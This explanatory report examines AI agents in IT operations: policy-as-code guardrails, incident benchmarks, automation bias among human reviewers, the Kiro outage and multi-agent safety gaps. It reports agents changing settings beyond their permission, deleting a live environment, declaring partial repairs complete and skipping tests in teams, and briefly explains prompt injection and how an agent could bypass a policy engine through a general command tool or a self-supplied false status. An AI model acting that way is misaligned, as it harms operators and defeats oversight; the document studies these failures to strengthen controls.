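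Tests of AI in software design lead to similar advice. In *An LLM-assisted approach to designing software architectures using ADD* (2025), a language model followed an established design method and made reasonable decisions, but a person had to review and correct each step. In *Collaborative LLM Agents for C4 Software Architecture Design Automation* (2025), a group of agents produced broader and more complex designs than a single agent, whose designs were clearer, more consistent and more feasible. The paper describes the results as useful as a starting point but not ready for production.

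### From a design to working configuration

An agent can also write the configuration files that create servers and networks. Researchers can measure much more about this task, because they can run the files and see what happens.

*Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) gives some support to Kyndryl's emphasis on a customer's own rules. Terraform is a widely used tool that builds cloud systems from text files. The researchers asked seven models to write these files for 17 tasks involving storage, encryption keys and private networks. One version of the instructions didn't mention security, another gave general guidance, and the most detailed listed the specific checks the files had to pass. Two security scanners then examined the files that were valid Terraform.

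Claude Opus 4 did best. On the less strict scanner, 4 of its 134 files passed without security instructions, 102 with general guidance and 124 with the full list. On the stricter scanner, which required a file to pass every check, the numbers were 0, 4 and 31. GPT-5.4 produced valid files more often than any other model, at 85%, but only two of its 141 files passed the stricter scanner even with the full list. A company therefore has to spell out its rules for the agent and then check the result with separate software. (Engineers often break such rules too.)

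Some older tests make language models look weaker than they are now. In *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026), the best model solved 34% of 100 tasks that involved editing cloud configuration, but the models dated from early 2025 and had one attempt at each task. Tests can also be faulty. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) reports that only 59% of the reference answers in IaC-Eval, a widely used Terraform test, passed Terraform's own planning check. Vargas and colleagues took their tasks from the same collection but judged the files with scanners instead of relying on those answers.

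More recent tests let agents try out their work before submitting it. In *FDE-Bench*, Ding, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 136 tasks that required getting an application running, then rebuilt each submission from scratch to see whether it worked. The models solved between 53% and 75% of the tasks. The most common failure, in about a third of the unsolved cases, was that the files built correctly but the services didn't start properly or stay up. On average, the models scored 31 percentage points higher on repairing a broken setup than on creating a new one. The repair tasks were different from the creation tasks and may have been easier, which could explain some of the gap. If the gap holds more widely, agents will be more dependable at correcting an engineer's design than at producing their own.

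A system can also work at first and fail later. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent software and model on 12 infrastructure tasks, such as recovering a crashed server. The best combination scored 89% on average but completed only 78% of its attempts perfectly. Across all 18, the agents passed 92% of the checks on whether the system worked, 81% on whether the fix would last, for example through a restart, and 39% on whether they had cleaned up afterwards. Leftover files and unfinished records can mislead whoever analyses the next change.

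The same caution applies to playbooks, the scripted procedures that Kyndryl runs in large numbers. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of research on agents in IT operations, notes that playbooks written by language models have passed tests as scripts, but that this doesn't show they are safe to run on live systems.

Human direction seems to help. Ding and colleagues had one practising engineer direct Claude Sonnet 5 on 25 of their tasks. Together, the engineer and the model solved 23, while the model alone solved 18. One engineer and 25 tasks are too few to estimate the gain reliably.

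## What keeps the agents within bounds?

Kyndryl's main safeguard is policy as code, in which software enforces a company's rules on an agent's actions. People also supervise the agents and approve some of their work. Kyndryl offers these products to many customers. Dina mentions them in the report on Toyota Finance, but exactly how the lender will use them is not public.

### From a written rule to an enforced one

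Suppose the invented lender lets an agent install patches by itself. The operations manual contains this rule: "Restart the customer database only in the approved hours and with a second person's approval, and never during the month-end billing run." An engineer might translate it like this:

```
ALLOW restart of customer_database
  IF the change request is approved
  AND the approver is not the author
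  AND the time is within the approved hours

FORBID restart of customer_database
  IF today is the last day of the month
  AND the time is between 20:00 and 22:30
```

Real policy languages look more like program code, but many follow the same logic. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, explains that its language Cedar allows an action only if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it, so an action that no rule mentions is blocked.

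When the agent tries to restart the database, the language model produces a request that names the tool and the target. Software between the model and its tools holds the request while a policy engine checks it against the rules. In Kyndryl's *How AI sees more clearly with policy as code* (2026), Patrick Gormley, who leads the company's data science and AI consulting, says engineers build such systems from "policy decision points" and "policy enforcement points". The decision point evaluates the request, and the enforcement point allows or blocks it.

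If the agent makes its request at 21:10 on Saturday the 31st, the engine finds that the second rule forbids it. The restart doesn't run, the agent receives a refusal, and the system adds a line to the log:

```
Sat 31st 21:10:04 | patch-agent | restart customer_database | REFUSED | month-end billing rule
```

An approved restart would leave a similar line. The check runs outside the agent's code, so the model can't override the engine, however convincing its reasoning. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* presents this separation as the main strength of its version. It also helps against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a ticket. A hidden instruction might lead the model to request a restart, but the engine would still block it. Cooper lists protection against prompt injection among the controls a company should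 design in from the start.

The engine can check only the requests that reach it. If the agent also had a general tool for running commands on the server, it could restart the database that way, and a rule about the restart tool wouldn't apply. Engineers would have to remove the general tool or write rules for it too.

Policy as code, which Gormley calls a "breakthrough innovation", is older than today's AI agents. Open Policy Agent's *Introduction* describes a free policy engine that separates policy decisions from their enforcement in ordinary software. The new use is on AI agents, programs whose next action nobody has written in advance.

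### Mistakes in the rules

Kyndryl says on its product page, *Policy as Code*, that it extracts rules from a customer's documents, procedures and existing workflows and converts them into code. AWS sells a tool for the same job, and its *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains which rules the conversion preserves. Dogwood is a newer AWS language that adds rules about what an agent did earlier.

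One example is a bank rule against starting a transfer unless the caller has proved their identity for the same account within the past 15 minutes. It translates well because it specifies the action, the account and the period. It would not translate if it said "recently" instead of giving a number of minutes. The tool sets aside instructions such as "exercise sound professional judgment" because they give the engine nothing to compare. The software can confirm that a translated rule is well formed, but a person still has to check that it means what its author intended.

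Changing one word in a rule can change what an agent is allowed to do. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a rule that caps an agent's total transfers at $5,000. If the agent sends three $2,000 transfers at the same moment, a rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has completed yet. If the rule adds up requested transfers instead, it blocks the third.

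A policy language may also be unable to express a rule. Dogwood can't recognise weekends or public holidays. In the AWS product, its rules about earlier events can look back at most 24 hours, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*, so a check on Saturday night would not find Thursday's approval for the restart. The lender's rule avoids this problem by checking the status of the change request. That status has to come from the ticketing system, because if the agent supplied it, the model could satisfy the rule with a false status.

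Kyndryl may use a different language with different limits. Any such product would still need someone to decide what "during the billing run" means.

### Three tests of Kyndryl's claims

In its February release, Kyndryl made four claims about policy as code. Agents take only the actions that the policies permit. Guardrails eliminate the operational effects of hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce. The system logs and can explain every action and decision. People supervise the agents through a dashboard.

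Gormley describes the first property strictly, saying that an agent can neither see nor act on an instruction that isn't in the code. Taken literally, this would make the agent little more than a script, unable to use a runbook note that nobody had coded. The product page describes a looser arrangement, where rules control which tools the model can use and people handle exceptions. This is more useful for impact analysis, but the model can make mistakes between one permitted action and the next.

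The rules block the restart at 21:10, and they would also block actions that nobody had thought to forbid. If the agent misread an old ticket, concluded that the standby copy of the database was obsolete and tried to delete it, the engine would refuse because no rule allows the deletion. The model's false statement would then do the lender no harm, as Kyndryl claims.

The rules can permit an action at the wrong time. The agent now requests the restart at 23:00 on the same Saturday. The engine allows it because a second person has approved the change, the time is within the approved hours, and the forbidden period ended at 22:30. But the billing run starts late on weekends, as in the earlier example, so the restart interrupts it, even though the log shows that the restart followed every rule.

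The engineer caused this failure by translating "during the billing run" into the hours shown in the job calendar. If the rule had checked whether the job was actually running, the engine would have blocked the restart.

Kyndryl can reasonably reply that it converts procedures as well as formal policies, so it could also turn the runbook's note about weekends into a rule. Its Kyndryl Bridge platform collects information about the state of customers' systems, which the engine could use to check whether the job had finished. Cooper argues that agents "can't act responsibly" without such a shared view. The product page also advertises a "digital twin", a simulated version of a workflow, where engineers might discover the clash before it happened in live operations.

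This works if somebody recognises that the rule needs to change. The runbook note only records that the job waits for a file. A person or a model has to infer from it that the restart rule is wrong, which is the same kind of work as the impact analysis.

In the third case, the agent only advises, and its advice leaves out a warning. It reads the calendar but not the runbook, and reports that it found no conflicts. An engineer then approves the patch for 23:00. The engine doesn't block anything because the agent never tried to do anything forbidden.

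Computer scientists have studied this limit for decades. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* identifies which rules software can enforce by watching a program and stopping it. *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, a set of slides, summarises the finding that such a monitor can enforce only "safety properties", which are rules whose violation can be detected from the steps taken so far. For example, a monitor can enforce "Never restart the database during billing", because the attempt itself breaks the rule, but not "Warn about the conflict at some point", because the warning could always come later.

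InfoQ reports that AWS plans to add rules about what must eventually happen. Even with those rules, the engine could require a warning about a conflict only if the conflict had already been identified, in which case the lender wouldn't need the agent to find it.

Engineers could still enforce part of the work by making the engine reject any report until the agent had opened the runbook for every job that depends on the database. This would catch an agent that looked only at the calendar, but not one that opened the runbook and misunderstood it.

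The claim to eliminate the operational effects of hallucinations is too broad, because a false "no conflicts found" can still lead to a failed billing run if someone believes it. Kyndryl could reply that the agent changed nothing and that a person made the decision. Engineers could also see from the log that the agent never opened the runbook, which would help them correct it afterwards. Gormley says people at Kyndryl's customers supervise the system and "don't just observe and report". These points are reasonable, but they leave protection against a missed warning dependent on the reviewer.

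The missing warning matters most for Toyota Finance if its agents mainly advise, which seems likely. Giving them read-only accounts would rule out most forbidden actions before a policy engine was involved. Policies could still limit which documents the agents open but wouldn't make their advice correct.

### Testing the agents and deciding who is in charge

Two other Kyndryl products cover some of what policy as code leaves out. Agentic AI Digital Trust, which Kyndryl (2025) announced that November, adds a register of a company's agents and a process for testing and certifying them. The register matters because a company can't write rules for agents it doesn't know about. Dina cites a survey of 685 chief information officers in which 81% lacked full oversight of agents that staff had built outside formal channels.

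Testing is the more useful addition for detecting missed warnings. The lender could give an agent 100 old change requests, including 20 with known conflicts, and count how many of those 20 it flagged. Kyndryl doesn't specify what an agent must achieve to earn its certificate, and a pass would be informative only if the test cases resembled the lender's own.

Agentic Service Management is mostly consulting. *Kyndryl launches agentic AI service management toolkit* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that consultants compare a customer's controls with standards such as ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and then plan a phased introduction of agents. The product is also meant to settle who authorises an agent, who can restrict or correct it, and whom it alerts when something goes wrong. At the invented lender, this would mean naming the person who can switch off the patch agent at 02:00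 on a Sunday.

### Why human approval can fail

People tend to accept automated advice and disregard information that contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. They may follow a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because the software gave no warning, as when an engineer approves the patch after reading "no conflicts found".

Early evidence came from aviation. Aviation Today (2000) describes an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which 80 students used a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. Students who had only the flight instruments responded to events much better than those whose aid failed. *Automation*, a paper on similar research, compared identical events with and without an aid. It concluded that having the aid caused people to miss problems, but also found that the aid modestly improved performance when it worked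 properly.

Adding a second reviewer may not help much. In another simulator study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events the automation failed to report. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss those events. This is discouraging for a lender that relies on two signatures, although change reviewers usually have more time than pilots and don't have to work side by side.

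A more recent experiment shows how large the effect can be. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
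|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The exact figures won't carry over to IT, because the AI was simulated and rating an image is quite different from looking for a conflict between two documents. An engineer can settle the matter by opening the runbook, whereas a radiologist often has to judge from the image alone. But the engineer has little reason to open it after a report of no conflicts.

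In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing AI agents, the 36 participants checked the agents' work by running tests and inspecting outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, even though they found far more of the defects on some tasks than on others. An engineer could similarly check that a patch installs correctly on a test system without learning anything about its effect on the billing run.

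A better dashboard may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. Kyndryl's dashboard may work better, but showing that would take evidence that supervisors catch more mistakes with it.

The number of approvals also matters. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repeated requests for approval wear people down until they review without thinking. One remedy is to send them fewer cases, as in a licensing example from Kyndryl's *Encode trust into regulated workflows*, where agents pass only true exceptions to human reviewers. This saves reviewers' attention for difficult cases, but under that rule the lender's patch would never reach them, because the agent found nothing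 exceptional about it.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most of this research uses artificial tasks. Engineers who know the systems and will have to repair any damage may be more careful than volunteers. But they may also be more tired, and they will have seen the agent be right many times.

Over-reliance can reduce the benefit of an agent. Suppose 20 proposed changes would cause incidents, and engineers working alone catch 12 of them. An agent catches 16, and the engineers act on all of its correct warnings. If they review the other four as carefully as before, they should find two or three more, for a total of about 18. If they trust the agent and find only a tenth of what it misses, the total is about 16. The lender then loses most of the benefit of the engineers' own review, but still catches more than the 12 it would without the agent.

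A weaker agent that people trust can be worse than none. If it catches only ten of the 20 and the engineers again find a tenth of the rest, the total is 11, one fewer than the engineers caught without help.

The lender could reduce the problem by asking reviewers to note the main risks before they read the agent's report. It could also slip a few change requests with known conflicts in among the real ones, count how many the reviewers approved, and withdraw them before anyone carried them out. Both measures would take some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

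### The self-stopping loom

Toyota Systems' head of finance IT called the approach jidoka, which means "automation with a human touch," according to Dina's report. The idea comes from Sakichi Toyoda, whose son Kiichiro founded Toyota's car business. Toyoda built looms that stopped by themselves when a thread broke. Ordinary power looms kept weaving faulty cloth until someone noticed, so workers had to keep watching them. With Toyoda's automatic loom of 1924, one worker could look after dozens of machines and go only to those that had stopped.

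Toyota later applied the principle to car production. Machines stop when they detect a fault, and workers on the assembly line can pull a cord when they notice one. The cord calls a team leader, and the line stops if the two can't solve the problem in time. Jidoka sounds the same as the usual Japanese word for automation, but Toyota replaces the character for "move" with one for "work" that contains the sign for a person.

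The finance IT head's reasons are not public beyond that short description. The word would be familiar to managers throughout the Toyota group, and using it presents AI agents as a continuation of how Toyota already works. It may also reassure staff that people will stay in charge. Dina mentions the word just after describing Kyndryl's policy controls, so the remark may have been about those controls specifically.

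A policy engine is quite similar to a loom that detects a broken thread. The engineer decides in advance what counts as a fault, the software detects it and blocks the action, and a person deals with the problem. This approach would also suit the full disk that stopped Toyota's plants in 2023, because software can measure free disk space.

Stopping is more complicated in IT, however. A stopped loom can usually wait for a worker without spoiling more cloth. If an agent shuts down the lender's applications and the engine blocks the next step of the patch, the card website stays offline until someone steps in. Engineers would need to have the engine check the whole plan before the agent begins, and give the agent permission to undo what it has done.

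The comparison with the loom does not hold for judgements. A broken thread is easy to detect because it differs physically from an intact one, but a mistaken "no conflicts found" reads exactly like a correct one, so nothing triggers a stop. The loom worker could safely ignore the running machines because the stopping mechanism was dependable, whereas a reviewer who ignores the changes an agent has passed is relying on a much less dependable check.

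The assembly line is a better model here than the loom, because workers can pull the cord when they notice a problem that no machine was built to detect. An agent could similarly stop and ask for help when two documents disagree or a runbook is missing. That would help when the agent recognises that it is unsure. If it misreads the weekend note and reports its answer with confidence, the engineers still have to notice the mistake.

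Jidoka also involves finding the cause of each stoppage so that it doesn't happen again. After the failed billing run, the lender's engineers could change the restart rule to check whether the job was still running. That would prevent the same clash next month, but not one involving a different job.

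## How well do AI agents do this kind of work, and how do they fail?

On several tests from 2026, the best AI agents solve roughly 55% to 65% of simulated IT incidents, but far fewer when many faults overlap. Initial success rates on two of the earliest tests were below 15%. All of these tests start with a system that has already failed, so they don't measure the work planned for Toyota Finance, where an agent reviewing changes has to predict a failure.

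### The first three tests

Researchers usually build a small version of a company's systems, break something in it and ask an agent to find or repair the fault. Most use Kubernetes, software that runs an application as many small programs across several machines.

IBM and the University of Illinois built one of the first tests of this kind. *ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025) describes its 94 scenarios: 42 incidents that resemble real ones in IBM's online services, 50 security compliance tasks and two cloud spending tasks. In an incident scenario, a demonstration web shop develops a fault and the agent receives an alert, such as a high error rate in the order system. The agent can search the logs and run commands on the shop, and it succeeds if the alert clears. Agents using leading models of the time resolved 13.8% of the incidents. Jha and colleagues reported 11.4% for a later version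 with 102 scenarios.

An alert can clear while the fault remains. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) points out that a simple loop that kept restarting programs could "solve" eight of 18 ITBench repair problems without fixing the fault.

A newer version, Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), gives the agent recorded data from 59 incidents instead of a live system. It tests only diagnosis, so its scores aren't comparable with the 2025 ones. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47% at launch in May. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol led with 56.2%, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*.

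*AIOpsLab* (Chen, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) also tested agents on live cloud applications. According to *RIVA* (2026), a later paper that uses the same test, AIOpsLab's software sets up the applications, introduces faults, simulates users and records how the systems behave. The four kinds of task are detecting a fault, locating it, identifying its cause and repairing it. The best agent scored 59% and GPT-4 with only a command line scored 49%, according to slides from a 2025 conference, also titled *AIOpsLab* (2025). The tasks were probably easier than ITBench's, since some only required agents to determine whether a fault existed.

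Clark and colleagues reran 34 problems from ITBench and AIOpsLab with models from early 2026. The Stratus agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, repaired the fault in 83% of its attempts. OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-5.4, gave the correct diagnosis in 77%. These older problems have therefore become fairly easy for agents, at least when nothing else is going wrong.

OpenRCA, the third early test, uses records of 335 real failures (68 GB in all) rather than a live system. The agent has to name the root cause of each failure. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) reports that the best model solved about 11% at first. In November, *DataTrace* (2026) reported that strong models still solved well under half. It also reported that many correct answers on OpenRCA's successor, which checks the agent's steps as well as its answer, had no proper support in the evidence.

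An agent's reasoning steps can also indicate that its answer is wrong. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) tested six models on OpenRCA and another set of system failures. They identified 16 common reasoning failures, some of which predicted whether the final answer would be right.

### A web shop that stops answering

In one of the public ITBench-AA tasks, customers of the demonstration shop are getting errors. To diagnose the problem, the agent receives a folder of records from the incident, including alerts, logs, a map of the services, and traces, which show the path of individual requests from program to program.

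The agent opens the alerts first and learns when the trouble began. The traces and logs from that period show that the failures involve traffic to the frontend, the program that produces the shop's web pages. The map shows which services connect to it. Finally, the agent reads the configuration files and finds a network policy, a rule about which connections Kubernetes lets through, that blocks the frontend. It submits that policy as the root cause. (The policy's name is "frontend-block-all-ports", which is more help than an engineer could expect in real life.)

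A model scores zero if it misses any root cause. If it finds them all, its score is the share of the components it named that were root causes. Here, naming only the policy would score 100%, naming the policy and the frontend would score 50%, and naming only the frontend would score zero.

This scoring penalises agents that list everything suspicious, and longer investigations often did worse. At launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 steps and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 steps and scored 46%. Models that investigated for longer tended to also list symptoms, or the tool the testers had used to create the fault. An agent that reviews changes needs to be equally selective, because every unnecessary warning takes up an engineer's time.

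### Harder tests from 2026

Clark and colleagues built SREGym because they thought the earlier tests were too tidy. It has 90 problems on live systems, including faults in disks and operating systems, and it can add small, unrelated disturbances while the agent works. Another language model grades the agent's written diagnosis with nine yes-or-no questions, and software then checks the repair.

Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code got both the diagnosis and the repair right in 61% of its attempts without the disturbances and 54% with them. On the 13 problems least like those in older tests, it did so in only 28% of attempts, even without the disturbances. In one of these problems, a disk intermittently failed to return data. In the attempts the researchers describe, the agents blamed the application and never checked the disk.

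*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard for repairs. Its 20 tasks use two real business applications and a workplace messaging system that the researchers built. A repair must restore service while simulated customers keep using it, survive a restart, preserve the data and change only the permitted settings. The best of the ten models, GPT-6 Astra, passed 64% of its attempts at its best setting. Averaged over all settings, it passed 59%, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%, and the other eight passed between 26% and 44%.

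In most tests, the agent deals with one incident at a time. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead introduced about 60 faults in an hour, with up to 11 active at once, and started the agent every two minutes to deal with them. The agent could earn one point per fault, split equally between grouping the right alerts, finding the cause and repairing the fault in time.

The best agent scored 41 out of 100. It used fixed rules to group the alerts and called a language model only to diagnose faults and plan repairs. A program that followed a runbook, with no language model, came second with 34. No method repaired more than about 2% of the faults before they ended, and some methods left the shop's users worse off than if nobody had intervened.

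The conditions were deliberately extreme, since few companies have a new fault every minute. The researchers also used inexpensive models, and the strongest models might do much better. But the ranking supports combining fixed code with a model, as in the calendar example.

| Test | What the agent works on | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| ITBench (Jha and colleagues) | Live web shop, 42 incidents | 14% resolved at first (2025) |
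| ITBench-AA (Artificial Analysis) | Records of 59 incidents | 47% in May 2026, 56% in November |
| AIOpsLab (Chen and colleagues) | Live cloud applications | 59% at first (2025) |
| 34 problems from ITBench and AIOpsLab (Clark and colleagues) | Live cloud applications | 83% repaired (2026) |
| OpenRCA | Records of 335 real failures | About 11% at first, still well under half in 2026 |
| SREGym (Clark and colleagues) | Live systems, 90 problems | 61% diagnosed and repaired (2026) |
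| Incident-Arena (Fu and colleagues) | Live business applications, 20 tasks | 64% repaired safely (2026) |
| SRE-Marathon (Tian and colleagues) | Live applications, about 60 overlapping faults | 41 points out of 100 (2026) |

### What goes wrong in the tests

Agents often settle on the first plausible explanation. Clark and colleagues found this in every agent they examined. In several cases, an agent found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because the evidence didn't fit the unrelated disturbance the agent was already investigating. At the invented lender, an agent could find a harmless overlap in the job calendar, report it as the cause and never look at the billing run.

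Agents also stop too early or too late. In Incident-Arena, they carried out every step of the reference solution in 1,638 attempts but still failed 672 of them. In about half of these failures, the agent declared the job finished while the system was still outside its normal range, for example because a backlog of work hadn't cleared. In nearly all the rest, the agent failed a safety check, often because it had kept making changes. The most common mistake of this kind was moving a maintenance window to another unsafe time.

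When a task had several faults, a partial repair could look like a complete one. Agents carried out only part of the reference solution in 595 attempts. They declared the work complete in 549 of those attempts, but only 15 of the 595 passed.

Overstepping is the most worrying failure for a company that gives agents write access. In 448 of the 1,948 failed attempts in Incident-Arena, the agent changed a setting that the task didn't permit it to change, usually in a different part of the system from the one with the fault. Fu and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents exceeded their authority in 56% to 68% of attempts when the instructions were vague. A policy engine could block many of these actions, but only if someone had worked out which settings each job required.

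More computing time does little to fix this. In Incident-Arena, pass rates rose from 39% at the lowest reasoning setting to 44% at the highest, while the average cost more than doubled. The difference in pass rates could be due to chance.

People still seem to be much better than AI agents at some of this work. Fu and colleagues cite a test of database problems in which human administrators made safe repairs in 93% of cases, compared with 18% for the best automated system. They also cite a study in which 40% to 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid repair. These findings are a reason to let an agent explain a problem before letting it act.

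### From diagnosing incidents to reviewing changes

If an engineer at the invented lender proposed the web shop's network policy as a change request, the agent would have no errors yet to trace back to their source. It would have to work out from the policy which programs need the connections that would be blocked. That would be easy here, because the policy blocks the whole frontend. The clash between the patch and the billing run is much harder to foresee, because the same patch would be harmless on almost any other night.

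An incident investigation also starts from a known problem, whereas most change requests are harmless. Fu and colleagues list 13 tests of agents on operations work. Only one fully includes cases where the right response is to change nothing, and another, AIOpsLab, partly includes them. The scores therefore barely measure false alarms, which can easily outnumber correct warnings, as the earlier example of 1,000 changes showed.

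Trial and error helps agents fix incidents but not review changes, because a reviewer can't see whether a change works until it goes live. In SREGym, agents repaired 22% to 62% of the problems they had first misdiagnosed. Sometimes a standard remedy happened to work, and sometimes the agents tried something else when the fault persisted.

Reviewing change requests could be easier than handling incidents in some respects. A request may wait several days for a decision, while Fu and colleagues gave their agents an hour. The reviewing agent also doesn't have to carry out a repair, which was the weakest stage in SRE-Marathon. There is no reliable way to convert a score of 56% or 64% into a share of risky changes caught.

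*The Last Human Gate* (2026) makes a similar distinction between ITBench's operational tasks and reviews of whether a project meets an organisation's requirements. ITBench's compliance scenarios are somewhat closer to a review, because the agent turns a written security rule into code, collects evidence and checks whether a system complies. Agents completed 25% of these scenarios in 2025.

SRE-Marathon also comes close to testing change review. Many of its faults are introduced through plausible changes to code or configuration, and the code changes first pass the usual automatic tests. Tian and colleagues chose this design partly because a study of a large cloud service had traced about 40% of its serious incidents to bugs in code or configuration. They could turn it into a test of change review by showing agents the faulty changes before release, mixed with many more sound ones.

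Until such a test exists, the scores are most useful as evidence about skills both jobs need, such as following dependencies through an unfamiliar system. An agent that can't trace a failure even after its symptoms appear would probably struggle to foresee one. But an agent that diagnoses incidents well could still be a poor reviewer if it raised too many false alarms.

### What companies report from their own operations

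There is much less evidence from companies' daily work than from tests, and most of it comes from vendors. MontyCloud, which sells cloud management software, worked with university researchers on a group of agents called MOYA. Parthasarathy, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2025) describe MOYA's answers as accurate and reliable in *Engineering LLM Powered Multi-agent Framework for Autonomous CloudOps*, and say that it balances autonomy with human control. Five of the paper's 11 authors work at MontyCloud.

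*Beyond Task Completion* (2025), which uses MontyCloud's platform as an example, explains why AI agents can look better than they are. Companies often measure whether an agent finished its task and how quickly, but an agent can do well on both while breaking a policy, skipping a check or acting without the information it needed. At Toyota Finance, a patch installed without an impact analysis would count as a success by those measures on any night when nothing else was running.

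The time savings at Kyndryl's manufacturing customer and in Toyota Finance's email project come from comparing the work before and after the agents were introduced, so they may include the effects of anything else that changed in the same period.

Some of the changes that operations teams have to check contain code written by AI. Clark and colleagues cite a report that found 1.7 times as many defects in AI-written code as in code written by people, and a survey in which 43% of AI-written changes caused problems after going live. The survey figure is hard to interpret without the same figure for human work.

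Even a careful company would struggle to measure whether an agent prevents incidents. The Royal Bank of Canada had about 33 changes a year that caused major incidents. That number would often vary by six or more between years by chance, so a fall to 27 after the bank introduced an agent would be weak evidence that the agent helped. The bank could learn more by giving reviewers the agent's report for a random half of all changes and comparing how many conflicts they found with and without it.

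### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In December 2025, an AWS system went down after engineers let Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes to it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises the Financial Times report that revealed this, which relied on four unnamed people. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which can be a sensible way to fix a test system, but customers were using this one. The resulting outage lasted 13 hours and mainly affected China.

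Employees told the Financial Times (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*) that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. A second person normally had to approve such a change, but in this case nobody required that approval.

Amazon says that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it acts, but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected". A spokesperson told CRN that the event was brief and that the cause was "misconfigured access controls—not AI" (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

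Both accounts could be true. Kiro's permissions allowed it to delete the system, but they don't explain why it did. Amazon's argument implies that an engineer with the same access could have made the same mistake, while the newspaper's sources say the decision was the agent's. Amazon sells Kiro and has a reason to play down its part. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, and according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, AWS never published its internal report on the outage. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the permissions and the agent's decision each contributed.

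Several ordinary checks could have prevented the outage. A second approver might have questioned the deletion. Narrower permissions, or a policy engine with no rule allowing the deletion, would have blocked it. AWS has since introduced "numerous safeguards".

The Financial Times reported a second outage that involved Amazon's AI tools, again without a second person's approval. Amazon says this outage didn't affect any service that customers use. Little else about it is public.

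An agent with a read-only account could not have deleted the system. It could have recommended the deletion, and an engineer who trusted it might have gone ahead, but would at least have seen the word "delete" first. The more likely failure for an advisory agent is a missing warning. If the lender's agent overlooked the billing run and the patch interrupted it, the incident report would probably list the patch, or the engineer who approved it, as the cause. Such failures may rarely become known as AI incidents, so the lack of public examples is weak evidence that advisory agents are safe.

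### Why a team of agents may check less

Developers often divide a job among several agents, as Cisco and Swisscom did to check network changes. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that used the same model and found that the teams' work was often less safe.

In one experiment, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each would already cost $1,445 on average. The agents had to decide how many cases to miss in order to save money.

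In the study, either one agent did all the work or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. With Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five Anthropic models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. In a second experiment, on recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A company therefore can't assume that a stronger model will make a safer team, or that a team that does well on one task will do well on another.

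The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it was missing patients, and less likely to fix the problem if they noticed it. Across all five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. When the researchers allowed for differences in testing, noticing and fixing, the gap shrank to about four points. This explanation fit the news experiment less well.

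Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat helped only some of the teams. The most dependable remedy had two parts. The manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the work, and one agent became the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any part of it. In teams with both, the share of cases caught was 32 percentage points higher than in ordinary teams. The written requirements alone seem to have made the agents more cautious without making them test more.

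All the models came from Anthropic, which also supported the research, and the goals in the two programming tasks could not be met together. The size of the gap may be quite different in IT operations, but the same could easily happen in a change review. Suppose the lender has one agent compare the hours in the job calendar, another summarise the runbooks and a third write the report. The second agent reads that the billing run starts late on weekends, but its task is to summarise the restart steps, so it leaves the note out and the third agent reports no conflicts.

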